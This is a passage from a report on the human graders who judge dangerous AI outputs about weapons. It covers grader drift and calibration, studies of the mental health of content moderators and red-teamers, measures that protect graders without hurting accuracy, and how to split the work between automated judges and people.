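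If the anchors or the mixed batch show drift, the team should recalibrate its graders by having them score practice outputs, compare their scores with the agreed grades and discuss the differences. This can fix a misreading of the rubric, but it doesn't correct grades already given. It also makes graders' judgments more alike, so a panel with a shared mistake may become more confident in it. Any anchor the team discusses is no longer a fair test, because the graders now know its grade.

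Statistical adjustment comes next because it needs good data from the earlier steps. With enough overlap between graders and periods, the Rasch model can estimate each grader's severity and remove it from the scores. Zhang and Yang cite work by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) that uses such models to correct human labels in AI evaluation. But adjustment can't remove a grader's random errors. In the Slovenian exam, Zupanc and Štrumbelj estimated that correcting for bias would reduce the median error only from 2 points to 1.5 on a 50-point scale, because most of the error was random. A single severity estimate also can't correct for a grader who has started to misjudge one type of output. When an adjustment changes which side of a danger threshold a model falls on, the team should publish both results and have people regrade the outputs near the threshold.

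Replacing a grader is the last resort, for someone who keeps drifting after recalibration or whose errors have no pattern that can be corrected. It exposes another person to the material, and the new grades can't be compared with earlier ones unless the newcomer also scores the anchors. It also doesn't solve drift that graders share, because a new grader may arrive with the same changed standard as the person who left. On Arena, each month's newcomers were 1.25 percentage points more likely than the previous month's to call both answers bad on their first vote.

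## What repeated exposure does to graders

Most of the evidence on repeated exposure to harmful material comes from content moderators, who review reported posts, images and videos and decide whether to remove them. Like graders, they apply written rules to unpleasant material and often can't talk about it. But much of what they see is graphic, and they may judge a thousand items in one shift.

### Surveys of content moderators

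*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024) reports an anonymous survey of moderators, who were recruited through professional networks and social media and asked to pass it on to colleagues. Of the 213 people who started it, 188 completed the CORE-10, ten questions about distress in the past week with a total score from 0 to 40. About 35% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 48% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. On a separate scale, 27% had low wellbeing, compared with about 15% of the general population.

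Nobody knows how many moderators saw the invitation and ignored it, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to respond. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced this problem by surveying one company that moderates content for the entertainment industry, where about 80% of the roughly 200 moderators replied. This time 24% scored in the moderate-to-severe range and 34% scored 13 or more.

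If all 40 or so moderators who didn't reply were well, the moderate-to-severe share would still be about 20%, slightly above the 17% that an earlier study found among students. The average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general population sample. Moderators at this company therefore seem more distressed than most people. The open survey may have exaggerated the problem, although its respondents were older, more often female and mostly from other parts of the world.

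Both surveys found more distress among people who saw distressing material every day. In the 2025 survey, they scored about 4.5 points higher than people who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored almost the same as people who saw it less often. This looks more like a step between weekly and daily exposure than the dose–response effect Spence and DeMarco describe. Even so, 16 of the 46 people who reported daily exposure (35%) scored in the non-clinical range, compared with 75 of the other 114 (66%).

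In the 2024 survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. Good working conditions may protect people from the effects of the material. But the most exposed moderators may also have had the worst conditions, or distress itself may have made people feel guilty and withdraw from colleagues. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. People who were already unwell may also have remembered more of the material as distressing, which would raise their reported exposure.

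In the 2025 survey, moderators who tackled problems directly were less distressed, and those who relied on denial, alcohol or drugs were more distressed. The results for emotion-focused coping, such as seeking comfort from others, are unclear because the paper links it to lower distress in one sentence and higher distress in the next.

*Content moderator coping strategies* analysed the same 213 people as the 2024 survey, so it isn't independent evidence. Those who talked to colleagues about upsetting material were less distressed. A fifth of the drinkers were drinking more than when they started the job, and this group was more distressed. The distress could as easily have caused the extra drinking as resulted from it.

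### Clinical interviews and a comparison group

None of these surveys included similar workers who didn't moderate content, and a high questionnaire score isn't a diagnosis. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues addressed both problems in *I've Seen Enough* (2025). They gave questionnaires to 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also studied 19 moderators near Seattle and 26 people there who labelled data or provided technical support and didn't expect to see distressing content. Trained interviewers assessed everyone in the Seattle groups and repeated the interviews three months later.

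The table shows the share of each group whose answers suggested depression. The two research teams used different questionnaires, so small differences between their studies mean little.

| Group | People | Probable depression |
|---|---|---|
| Open survey, 2024 | 188 | 48% |
| One company, 2025 | 160 | 34% |
| International moderators (Gauthier and colleagues) | 166 | 49% |
| Seattle moderators (Gauthier and colleagues) | 19 | 42% |
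| Seattle comparison workers (Gauthier and colleagues) | 26 | 31% |

The comparison workers' 31% is far above the usual rate in the general population. Without the comparison group, a reader might have attributed the moderators' entire 42% to the material. The 11-percentage-point difference between the Seattle groups wasn't statistically significant, but a real effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

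The questionnaire also indicated probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 5 of the 19 Seattle moderators (26%), but interviewers diagnosed it in only one (5%). With so few people, one case in 19 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. But the gap is a good reason to be careful with the international figure of 26%, which comes from the same questionnaire without interviews.

Gauthier and colleagues report that interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the comparison workers'. Much of this gap may come from the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma, and repeated exposure to traumatic material at work counts as one. All 19 moderators qualified, but only one of the 26 comparison workers did, and the other 25 seem to have received a score of zero. On the questionnaire,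 the two groups' severity scores didn't differ significantly.

The study estimated that moderators were eight times as likely as comparison workers to have a current mood disorder. This estimate is based on three cases among the moderators and none among the others. If three cases fell at random among the 45 people, all three would be in the moderator group about 7% of the time. The moderators were also about twice as likely to have had major depression at some point in their lives, but some of those episodes may have come before the job.

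Hours spent on distressing content did not predict symptoms in either sample. Most participants spent only two to four hours a day on it, perhaps because employers set limits, so there may have been too little variation to reveal an effect. Frequent negative thoughts, stress and avoidant coping predicted symptoms better, including symptoms three months later. But the three-month predictions did not account for how unwell people were at the start. Someone who was already depressed would probably have had more negative thoughts at the start and more symptoms three months later.

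The longest follow-up, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), tracked 311 moderators who worked at the outsourcing company TaskUs and were taking part in its resilience programme. All the researchers also worked at TaskUs. The moderators' secondary traumatic stress, meaning trauma symptoms from other people's suffering, did not rise significantly over about a year. Their burnout got slightly worse, and so did their resilience and satisfaction with helping people.

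This is mildly reassuring, but the study had no comparison group and only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the third survey. On the second survey, those 131 had averaged 20.4 for secondary traumatic stress on a scale from 10 to 50, while the other 180 had averaged about 22.3, judging from the published averages. The gap is small, and some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but it is what one would expect if the people under most strain left first. TaskUs screens applicants for their likely ability to cope, so the results may not apply to people hired without such screening.

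### A patient in Barcelona and the court record

Averages can hide severe individual cases. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who came to a Barcelona clinic after five years as a moderator. She had seen images of sexual assault and child abuse. She had been having daily panic attacks for a year, along with intrusive images, vivid nightmares and intense fear for her son's safety. Therapy and an antidepressant helped only partly. Her symptoms closely matched the content of her work, which makes the job a plausible cause, but one case can't show how often this happens.

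Courts have heard many similar claims. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by moderators who accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. The settlement doesn't establish that the work caused the injuries, but a Spanish court has ruled that a moderator's mental illness was due to work, as Spence and DeMarco note.

In Kenya, the disputes involve Facebook's parent company, Meta, and the outsourcing company Sama, also known as Samasource. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that 30 former moderators are suing for an average of 120 million Kenyan shillings each. One of them accuses the companies of intimidation and of dismissing workers who didn't comply. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that Meta was still under pressure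 over its Nairobi moderators' mental health in November 2026.

AI companies face similar complaints. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes workers for ChatGPT, Meta and TikTok demanding that companies acknowledge the harm the work does to people. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo) describes serious psychological harm to Sama's workers, who helped train algorithms as well as moderating posts.

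Some disputes are mainly about jobs and pay. In September 2026, a Spanish union asked a court to cancel 2,062 layoffs in Barcelona, where the outsourcing company Telus had moderated content for Meta. The union called the layoffs retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the affected workers had already taken legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

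Lawsuits can reveal conditions that companies would prefer to keep private, but they can't show how common harm is. People who feel well have little reason to sue, and both sides choose evidence that helps their case.

### Separating the material from the job

Moderators often face disturbing material, strict targets, secrecy and insecure contracts together, so it is hard to tell how much harm each one does. They may have 10 to 30 seconds to decide and may have to be right more than 95% of the time. Many work for outside vendors, with lower pay and less protection than the platform's own staff. The 2024 survey didn't record who employed its respondents, so it couldn't separate the effects of exposure from those of the contract.

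In Gauthier and colleagues' data, nearly 80% of the international moderators earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less, while 58% of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000. Probable depression affected 49% of the international group and 42% of the Seattle group, and the rates of probable PTSD were almost identical. Low pay is therefore probably not the main explanation for these symptoms, although the cost of living also differs and the Seattle group had only 19 people.

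Working conditions may sometimes affect moderators' wellbeing more than the material does. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, 89 moderators had previously worked in customer support, and half of them said their wellbeing had improved after the move. Dealing with angry customers all day may be worse than moderating, at least at a company where fewer than a third of moderators saw distressing content every day. Specialists who grade weapons material are likely to have better pay and more control over their time than most moderators, so moderators' rates of illness are a poor estimate of the specialists' rates.

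### Inventing harm instead of reviewing it

Some graders also work as red-teamers. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that the "interactional labor" of red-teaming creates risks beyond those of moderation. Red-teamers help create the harmful material, whereas moderators judge what other people have made. A red-teamer repeatedly imagines what an attacker would want, plays the attacker, gets the model to produce harmful text and records it. Success depends on producing something worse.

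Pendse and colleagues support the argument with research on people who take an active part in causing harm. US veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers have high rates of depression and intrusive thoughts. One explanation is moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people act against their moral beliefs or see others do so.

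Red-teaming may be stressful even for people who know they are harming nobody. As evidence, Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated character. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the character wasn't real. The stress was weaker when they communicated with the character only by text, which suggests that a red-teamer typing into a chat window may also react less strongly.

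Some actors who played seriously ill patients for medical trainees developed similar symptoms in daily life, and others had their characters' nightmares. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers who repeatedly adopt an attacker's viewpoint could also find it harder to keep the role separate from themselves.

Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy with other professions. They did not measure red-teamers' mental health, and their comparison with killing is a considerable stretch. They also misquote the 2024 survey, saying that 93.1% of moderators had moderate to severe distress. That was the share who scored outside the healthy range, while 34.6% had moderate to severe distress. The distinction between reviewing harm and inventing it still seems sound, but nobody yet knows how much it matters.

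### What AI workers report

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) provide some direct evidence in *AURA*. In the summer of 2023, they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22 such workers. Participants described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and being constantly on guard. One had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors wrote. Another described the job as "scarring" their brain for money. Some red-teamers felt worse about themselves the better they were at getting a model to produce harmful output.

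One red-teamer eased this feeling by using prepared prompts, which they preferred because then "I didn't come up with this". This fits Pendse and colleagues' argument that authorship matters, but it is only one person's account.

The survey results are less alarming than the quotations. Average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours with the material each week slept worse, but hours of exposure accounted for only about 13% of the variation in sleep. Zhang and colleagues later showed 14 content workers a list of 11 challenges, and moral injury was among the three that drew the least agreement.

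The study provides little evidence about red-teaming on its own, because only nine of the 67 people surveyed did any, and five of those also did other content work. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, while most of the full group spent 30 to 40, so their shorter exposure could have hidden a larger effect per hour. Technology companies and their vendors helped recruit participants and may have left out their unhappiest staff.

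In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. They also warn that people may avoid help because of stigma or lack of time, so unused support doesn't show that the work is safe. The organisers of one public red-teaming event called it safe because no one had used the therapists on call. However, participants in one of Anthropic's early red-teaming studies generally felt positive about their tasks.

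### When the material is a laboratory protocol

None of these studies singled out people who grade dangerous outputs about weapons, so the risk to them remains unmeasured. Moderators are an imperfect guide to that risk because the material they review is different. The standard definition of PTSD covers people whose work repeatedly exposes them to distressing details of traumatic events, including through images and video. A protocol for growing a virus describes no victim or traumatic event, and to a virologist it may read much like the papers they routinely read.

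For this reason, flashbacks and nightmares like the Barcelona patient's are probably less common among weapons graders. There are exceptions, such as a scenario that describes in detail how people would die. A grader whose red-teaming job mixes weapons with child abuse and torture may also face the same risks as a moderator.

Other burdens, such as dread, seem more likely, though the evidence for them is indirect. A moderator can remove an abusive video, but a grader who concludes that a protocol would work has learned that a machine can write it and that other machines may soon do the same. The grader could keep thinking about this long after forgetting the details of the text.

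Weapons graders also carry more responsibility for each decision than moderators do. A moderator makes many decisions, most of which have limited consequences. A weapons grader may be one of three experts whose ratings help decide whether a company releases a model. If the grader misses a dangerous output, the mistake may come to light only after an attack, while a false alarm can delay a release and bring pressure from colleagues. Moderators in the 2024 survey who got feedback about the value of their work were less distressed, but a weapons grader can rarely learn that a rating prevented harm.

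Expert red-teamers may also feel moral unease, because they use their knowledge to help a model get further with a weapons plan. Someone who has spent a career preventing disease may find this harder than reading the finished plan, while others may see it as a natural extension of biodefence work. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not feel free to refuse a red-teaming request, which would make any moral conflict worse.

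Secrecy could add to these effects, and how much may depend on whom graders can't talk to. In *Content moderator coping strategies*, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while talking to people outside work was not clearly linked to distress. If weapons graders are similar, having no colleagues to talk to could be worse than having to keep details from their families. A specialist on a panel of three who works alone at home and can't discuss an answer until the scores are final could be very isolated. Secrecy can also make it harder to get professional help. Some moderators hold back from counsellors for fear of traumatising them, and a weapons grader also has to worry about revealing an information hazard.

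A reasonable guess is that weapons specialists who grade AI outputs experience less trauma than content moderators, though possibly more worry. They often grade for days or weeks at a time rather than full-time for years, and many have chosen careers that involve dangerous pathogens or chemicals. Reading a technical answer for an hour also gives them more control over the pace than watching a queue of videos does.

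### Does exposure change verdicts?

Exposure could affect graders' health and also their accuracy, for example if they become numb to the material, avoid the worst of it, or rush.

Numbness is the best-supported effect of repeated exposure. Spence and Bifulco, in *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, interviewed moderators who described becoming desensitised. One of the workers Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" their judgment. This comment directly concerns the quality of decisions, but it is one worker's account of their own work, and no one checked that worker's decisions for errors.

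Exposure can also make people more sensitive. One participant in the same study felt both hardened and hypersensitive, and another could no longer watch programmes that involved violence or harm to children. A numb grader would probably miss more dangerous outputs, while a hypersensitive one would raise more false alarms. If a panel contains both, its average score could stay the same while its verdicts become less reliable.

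Numbness may affect weapons grading less than content moderation. Moderators rely partly on their own reactions to recognise disturbing content, so a moderator who no longer reacts loses one way of recognising it. Whether a weapons protocol works depends on its steps and quantities, which a grader can check without an emotional reaction. In weapons grading, numbness is more likely to affect judgments with no clear test, such as whether an answer is worrying enough to send to a second expert.

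Avoidance could do more damage because it is harder to notice. A grader who dreads the material might skim the most dangerous part of an answer, skip a literature search or choose "can't tell" to get the item off their screen. The moderator surveys linked avoidance to worse symptoms, but they measured it as a way of coping with stress in general and did not examine whether people who avoided their problems also made more mistakes. Falling reading times on high-hazard answers could be a warning sign, but reading times also fall as graders gain experience, so a team would need to check accuracy too.

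Content moderators are known to rush, since quotas reward speed and some workers feel guilty about taking breaks. Rushing would matter more in weapons grading, where checking one answer properly can take over an hour and a single wrong quantity may be what makes the answer fail. But an exhausted grader would also rush through harmless chemistry, so rushing alone doesn't show that dangerous material is the cause.

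The evidence that exposure changes verdicts is weak. It consists of a few workers' self-descriptions and some plausible reasoning, and none of the health studies compared symptoms with error rates. Moderation companies may already have the data to test this, since those with accuracy targets must keep some record of mistakes and often know what each person reviewed. They could check whether the same moderator makes more errors after a week of graphic material than after a week of spam.

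An evaluation team could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning some graders to read weapons answers for a week and others to read equally long and difficult harmless protocols, then having both groups grade the same known-answer items. If the first group missed more, the material would be the likely cause, because both groups would be equally tired and practised. Few teams have enough specialists to detect a small effect this way, but several developers could pool their results without sharing the dangerous text.

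## Protecting graders without losing accuracy

A measure that protects graders can also change their verdicts, so researchers need to test both whether it reduces distress and whether graders still make correct decisions. They have tested both for only a few measures, most of which alter the images shown to content moderators.

### Blurred and grey images

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested both options in two online experiments. In the first, 309 crowd workers learned rules modelled on Facebook's and judged whether 32 images, most of them disturbing, broke those rules. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see the images unmodified, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. They measured the workers' mood and anxiety before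 and after the task. They then had the workers read science articles for five minutes and press a key whenever one of the images came to mind uninvited.

Neither change helped. Mood and anxiety worsened by similar amounts in all three groups. The blur group had about 40% more intrusive memories than the group that saw the originals, though this could be chance. People who saw blurred images also reported trying hard to imagine the missing details, which may be why hiding them made no difference.

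In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Seventy per cent chose the originals, and half of those said they wanted to make accurate decisions. People who chose greyscale or blur fared no better, and they found their intrusive memories more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people had picked the milder formats. Yet about two-thirds of the greyscale group and half of the blur group said their format had softened the impact. A team that judges a tool only by asking graders whether it helps could therefore keep an ineffective one.

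Accuracy hardly differed between formats. Every group correctly judged an average of at least 13.4 of the 14 images that clearly broke the rules. But the test was too easy to reveal much loss of accuracy. Lewitzka and colleagues had picked blur levels at which people could still identify the images. They also excluded anyone who misjudged more than three clear violations, which would have removed people who did badly because of the blur. They call the accuracy check exploratory.

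An earlier experiment did find that blurring images made graders less accurate. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) had crowd workers sort nine images each into categories such as graphic, sexual or safe. A medium fixed blur lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one by 27. Workers who could lift the strong blur themselves were about as accurate as those who saw clear images.

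How workers removed the blur seemed to matter. When moving the mouse over part of the image cleared it temporarily, 18% of workers agreed that such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw clear images. When workers had to click on each part, 51% agreed, perhaps because the clicking was tiring. These groups had only about 30 to 40 people each, and responses to nine images are weak evidence of how a full-time job would feel. The balance of good and bad feelings did not differ significantly between designs.

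Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurred images with working moderators at Google. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, the moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. Positive mood rose with greyscale and fell with blur, which moderators found frustrating. Negative mood did not change with either. Everyone saw the unaltered images first, so the moderators' expectations could explain the improvement with greyscale. Later papers differ on whether accuracy fell. Das and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a fixed blur lowers accuracy, while Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, write that performance did not suffer.

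These studies give little reason to impose a fixed blur or greyscale. A blur that people can remove from each image is more promising, since it maintained accuracy and reduced at least one measure of strain. Researchers still need to repeat that result with professional moderators over weeks.

### Hiding parts of a text

Weapons graders mostly read text, which upsets people through its meaning. Park and colleagues tried to soften that meaning without losing it. They gave 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, to 80 people in four equal groups. One group read the original comments. Another read them with the name of the person or group under attack covered. A third read versions where a language model had replaced offensive phrases with milder ones. The fourth read comments with both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

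Mood and fatigue worsened by similar amounts in all four groups. As with the blurred images, people seemed to overestimate the protection, and 75% agreed that the milder wording had protected their wellbeing.

Average accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group. The share of hateful comments that people caught varied more, from 54% with covered names to 71% with both changes and the option to reveal, compared with 62% for the original comments. None of these differences was statistically significant. But with 20 people per group and individual scores varying so much, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more, so covering the names could still have made people miss many more hateful comments. The milder wording also increased the time people took from about 18 minutes to 26.

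People who read altered comments rated them 0.3 to 0.4 points less hateful on a five-point scale, which is the most worrying result for weapons grading. The difference may not matter to a moderator who only decides whether to delete a comment. But a weapons grader who scored altered text 0.4 points too low would make the model look safer than it is, and the error could change the result near a danger threshold.

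A team could summarise a weapons answer, cover some passages, or show only the decisive steps, but each method can remove the details that determine whether the answer is dangerous. "Calibrates the pH meter, then measures the sample" could summarise both a correct procedure and one that calibrates the meter against tap water. Likewise, a workable weapons protocol may differ from a useless one in a single quantity. A grader may miss a dangerous answer if the summary omits a necessary detail, because the answer then looks too vague to use. The grader may also raise a false alarm over a useless answer that looks workable only because the summary left out a mistake.

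Even a good summariser often loses details. Suppose ten details determine whether an answer works, and a summary has a 95% chance of keeping each one. If the losses are independent, the summary keeps all ten only about 60% of the time. A language model writing the summary may also correct an error in the answer without noting the change. Graders can therefore use summaries to check what a model was asked and whether it complied, but not whether its instructions would work.

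Another problem with showing graders only the decisive steps is that somebody must first identify those steps, which is much of the grading. The resulting document is also shorter and more useful to an attacker, so protecting graders this way would increase the information hazard.

Covering passages makes more sense when they aren't evidence for the verdict. A jailbreak may wrap its request in a violent story, and an answer may describe how victims would die. A grader can usually judge the protocol without reading the story or the description. Software could replace such passages with a neutral label, such as "description of injuries, 120 words", and let the grader reveal the text with one action. The text shouldn't be deleted, since a story can contain a working step. Someone also needs to read a sample of the covered passages to check that the software covers the right ones.

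Covering part of an output can't do much about dread, though, because a grader who can reach the correct verdict will still learn that the protocol would work.

### The TaskUs resilience programme

Employers can also leave the material unchanged and train people to cope with it. Savio and colleagues followed moderators at TaskUs who attended regular sessions that used role play, games and discussion to teach skills such as calming the nervous system and thinking flexibly. Licensed mental health professionals and trained coaches ran the sessions during paid working hours, and attendance was 80–90%.

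The study ran for 18 months, but no moderator was followed for that long. At the last survey, moderators had been in the job for an average of 13.6 months, about 11 months longer than at the first. Among the 131 moderators (of 311) who completed all three surveys, secondary traumatic stress stayed roughly level, while burnout rose by 1.2 points and satisfaction with helping people fell by 1.6, on scales from 10 to 50. Resilience, which the programme aimed to build, fell by 0.9 points on a 40-point scale. These declines were small but statistically significant.

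The study had no comparison group, so the researchers set their results against published figures, including lower resilience scores among ambulance staff and combat troops. That comparison is weak because TaskUs hires moderators partly for their ability to cope, and the moderators' resilience was already at its highest in the first survey. The results don't show whether the programme prevented serious harm or did nothing.

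The researchers did not deliver the sessions, but they all worked for TaskUs and were evaluating their own employer's programme. Savio and colleagues argue that withholding support from a control group would have been unethical. They suggest comparing different programmes, or different amounts of the same one, so that everyone gets help. Such a trial should also record moderators' errors, because this study measured only how people felt.

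### Limits, breaks and the right to decline

Employers can change the working day too. Most of the evidence for doing so comes from surveys or from other professions:

| Measure | Basis | Possible effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exposure | Surveys, with mixed results | Less fatigue, but pressure to rush near a deadline |
| Pleasant images or clips | Experiments, with mixed results | Unclear |
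| Rotation | Practice in social work | More errors if graders move outside their field |
| Right to decline a category | Ethical argument | Gaps where only one expert is qualified |
| Peer support | Surveys and practice | Loss of blinding if graders discuss answers too early |
| Independent counselling | Surveys and practice | Probably little |

The surveys suggest limiting exposure by giving graders whole days off from the material, because distress was associated with daily exposure in one study and unrelated to hours of exposure in another. Surveys can't show that daily exposure causes distress, but if it does, two long sessions a week would be better than a short one every day.

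A fixed limit on exposure won't suit every grader. Pendse and colleagues describe conflict journalists who treat disturbing images like a dose of radiation and learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more, missing deadlines or doubting the purpose of their work. Graders could do the same, though someone who has become numb may not notice them.

Showing people pleasant material during breaks has had mixed results. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* found that placing pleasant clips between disturbing videos reduced negative emotions, as did a filter that made the videos look like cartoons. In *Awe versus aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts, with pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. The pictures did little good, and people who had moderated for longer had stronger negative feelings. Free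 time away from the screen may work better, but neither experiment shows this.

Pendse and colleagues borrow the idea of rotation from social work, where managers vary each person's cases to prevent exhaustion. A team grading answers about weapons has less freedom to rotate people, because a virologist who moves to chemistry will make more mistakes. The virologist could instead alternate between dangerous answers and harmless virology protocols. Some of these protocols could already have a known correct grade, which would also help the team measure errors.

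A right to decline works best when graders can use it in advance, for whole categories of items. A biologist might agree to grade production methods but decline scenarios about attacks on crowds, without having to give a reason. If graders could decline only after opening an item, the ungraded items would tend to be the worst ones, and leaving them out would make the model look safer than it is. The team should still let graders stop partway through an item, then record it as ungraded and send it to another expert.

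The contract should guarantee that graders who decline won't lose pay or future work. The team also needs a second expert in each subject, because otherwise a grader who declines knows that nobody else can do the job.

Peer support can conflict with blinding, but a regular meeting after the scores are final avoids the problem, especially if people discuss how the work felt and not the technical details. Pendse and colleagues suggest paying experienced workers to act as peer supporters. For red-teamers, they also suggest the routines actors use to step out of a role, such as discussing the part with others afterwards. A red-teamer could keep a separate username or computer profile for playing the attacker and log out of it after each session. Pendse and colleagues propose trials of such routines but did not run any.

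### Confidential care under secrecy rules

Moderators often avoid counsellors provided by their employer, partly because they fear the counsellor will report back. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend keeping care providers clearly separate from the employer. They cite a survey of moderators in which having access to mental health services was associated with less distress, but using them was not. People in distress are more likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't show that counselling fails.

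Keeping counseling independent of the employer takes some care when the panel is small. If the employer pays for each session and has only three graders, the invoice may reveal who went. Paying an outside provider a flat fee would prevent that.

Secrecy agreements are the other barrier. Pendse and colleagues note that such agreements may not cover a red-teamer's feelings about the work, which would let people from different companies support one another. But a grader who could face legal action shouldn't have to rely on "may". The contract could state two permissions:

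- **To any licensed clinician,** the grader may say that they assess AI answers about weapons, and may describe their symptoms, fears, working hours and conflicts with the employer.
- **To a clinician whom the team has screened as it would a grader,** the grader may also describe the content of an answer if treatment depends on it.

Treatment will rarely require technical detail. A therapist can learn a lot from "I keep thinking about an answer that I believe would work" without hearing any of the steps. Even a screened clinician should keep quantities and methods out of the notes, which other people may read. The contract should also state when local law allows or requires a clinician to break confidentiality, such as when a patient seems likely to harm others. Otherwise, a weapons expert may worry that describing an intrusive thought will sound like a threat.

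These clauses are a proposal and haven't been tested in trials. They shouldn't affect accuracy directly, but they might help a struggling grader get treatment before their grading suffers.

### Letting models handle some of the material

A team can also reduce exposure by having a language model write the prompts. To build AFRIGUARD, Azime and colleagues had Grok 3 write local scenarios and about 2,000 prompts for each of ten African languages, partly to reduce people's direct and repeated contact with sensitive material. They also gave participants safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support.

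People still had to read what the model wrote. Three native speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe, and people also assigned its category and checked the translation. The method mainly spared people from inventing harmful requests. That may help red-teamers a lot if writing such requests is part of what troubles them, but the design alone doesn't show that anyone felt better.

Prompts written by a model can also make the test less accurate. Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 partly because other models' safeguards blocked some sensitive scenarios. In a weapons test, such refusals could leave the prompt set without the most important requests, so an expert should check it for gaps.

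Automated judges can reduce reading further by removing obvious cases, but a larger share of the remaining outputs will be dangerous. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are dangerous and a judge correctly removes 900 safe ones. A grader who reads 100 outputs a month will now see 20 dangerous ones instead of an average of two. The remaining outputs are also the hardest to judge. Pendse and colleagues expect a similar effect in red-teaming, where automation may leave people with the most extreme material.

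Whether graders benefit depends on what the employer does with the time it saves. If it keeps all ten graders and shortens their hours, each still sees two dangerous outputs but reads far fewer safe ones. If it keeps only one grader, that person sees all 20 dangerous outputs.

Graders may be more accurate when dangerous outputs are concentrated in their pile, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. A team that wants to protect its graders could dilute the pile with harmless outputs, but this might lose some of that accuracy. The random sample of passed outputs that the team mixes in for blinding already dilutes the pile somewhat.

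### An illustrative week for one grader

The schedule below is an example for a virologist who grades long answers and has already declined certain categories. No study has tested it.

| Day | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Grade two weapons answers | Grade harmless virology protocols, some with known answers |
| Tuesday | Try out new rubric wording on harmless protocols | Training or the grader's own research |
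| Wednesday | Grade two weapons answers, one of them an anchor item | Grade harmless protocols |
| Thursday | The grader's own research | A paid free hour, with an independent counsellor available |
| Friday | Grade one weapons answer and submit the week's final scores | Meet other graders to talk about how the work felt, then finish early |

Software covers graphic passages that don't seem to affect the verdict, and the grader can reveal them. The grader can take a break or hand an answer back at any time. On Fridays, the grader fills in a short wellbeing questionnaire that goes to the counsellor, not the employer. The team sees only the results on known-answer and anchor items, and reviews the workload if accuracy falls. A grader who feels worse can reduce the workload without explaining why.

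A grader who grades five answers a week, at about an hour and a half each, spends roughly seven and a half hours a week on weapons material. At that pace, the 59 known-dangerous items that could rule out a miss rate above 5% would take 12 weeks, even with no other weapons answers to grade. A team that waits until a release is near will be tempted to fill the grader's free days with grading. It can avoid this by spreading the known-answer items over the year and screening extra graders early.

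## Dividing the work between judges and people

One grader reading five outputs a week would need about 38 years to read 10,000. An automated judge therefore has to do most of the reading, and the team has to decide which outputs people should read and how to use their verdicts.

The batch from the earlier example shows how much depends on that decision. Of its 10,000 outputs, 100 are dangerous, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the dangerous outputs and 95% of the safe ones. It flags 590 outputs, of which 95 are dangerous, and passes 9,410, of which 5 are dangerous.

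### Who reads what

If each output takes 20 minutes, one person needs about 3,300 hours to read the whole batch, nearly two years of full-time work. Two blind graders who each read the 590 flagged outputs need about 390 hours between them. If the outputs were long protocols that take an hour and a half each, both figures would be four and a half times as large.

Reading fewer outputs can also produce better verdicts. Suppose every grader misses 10% of dangerous outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. When two graders disagree, a third blind grader decides. If all errors are independent, the designs compare like this:

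| Design | Outputs people read | Hours | Dangerous outputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader reads everything | 10,000 | 3,300 | 10 | 495 |
| Two graders read everything | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3 | 72 |
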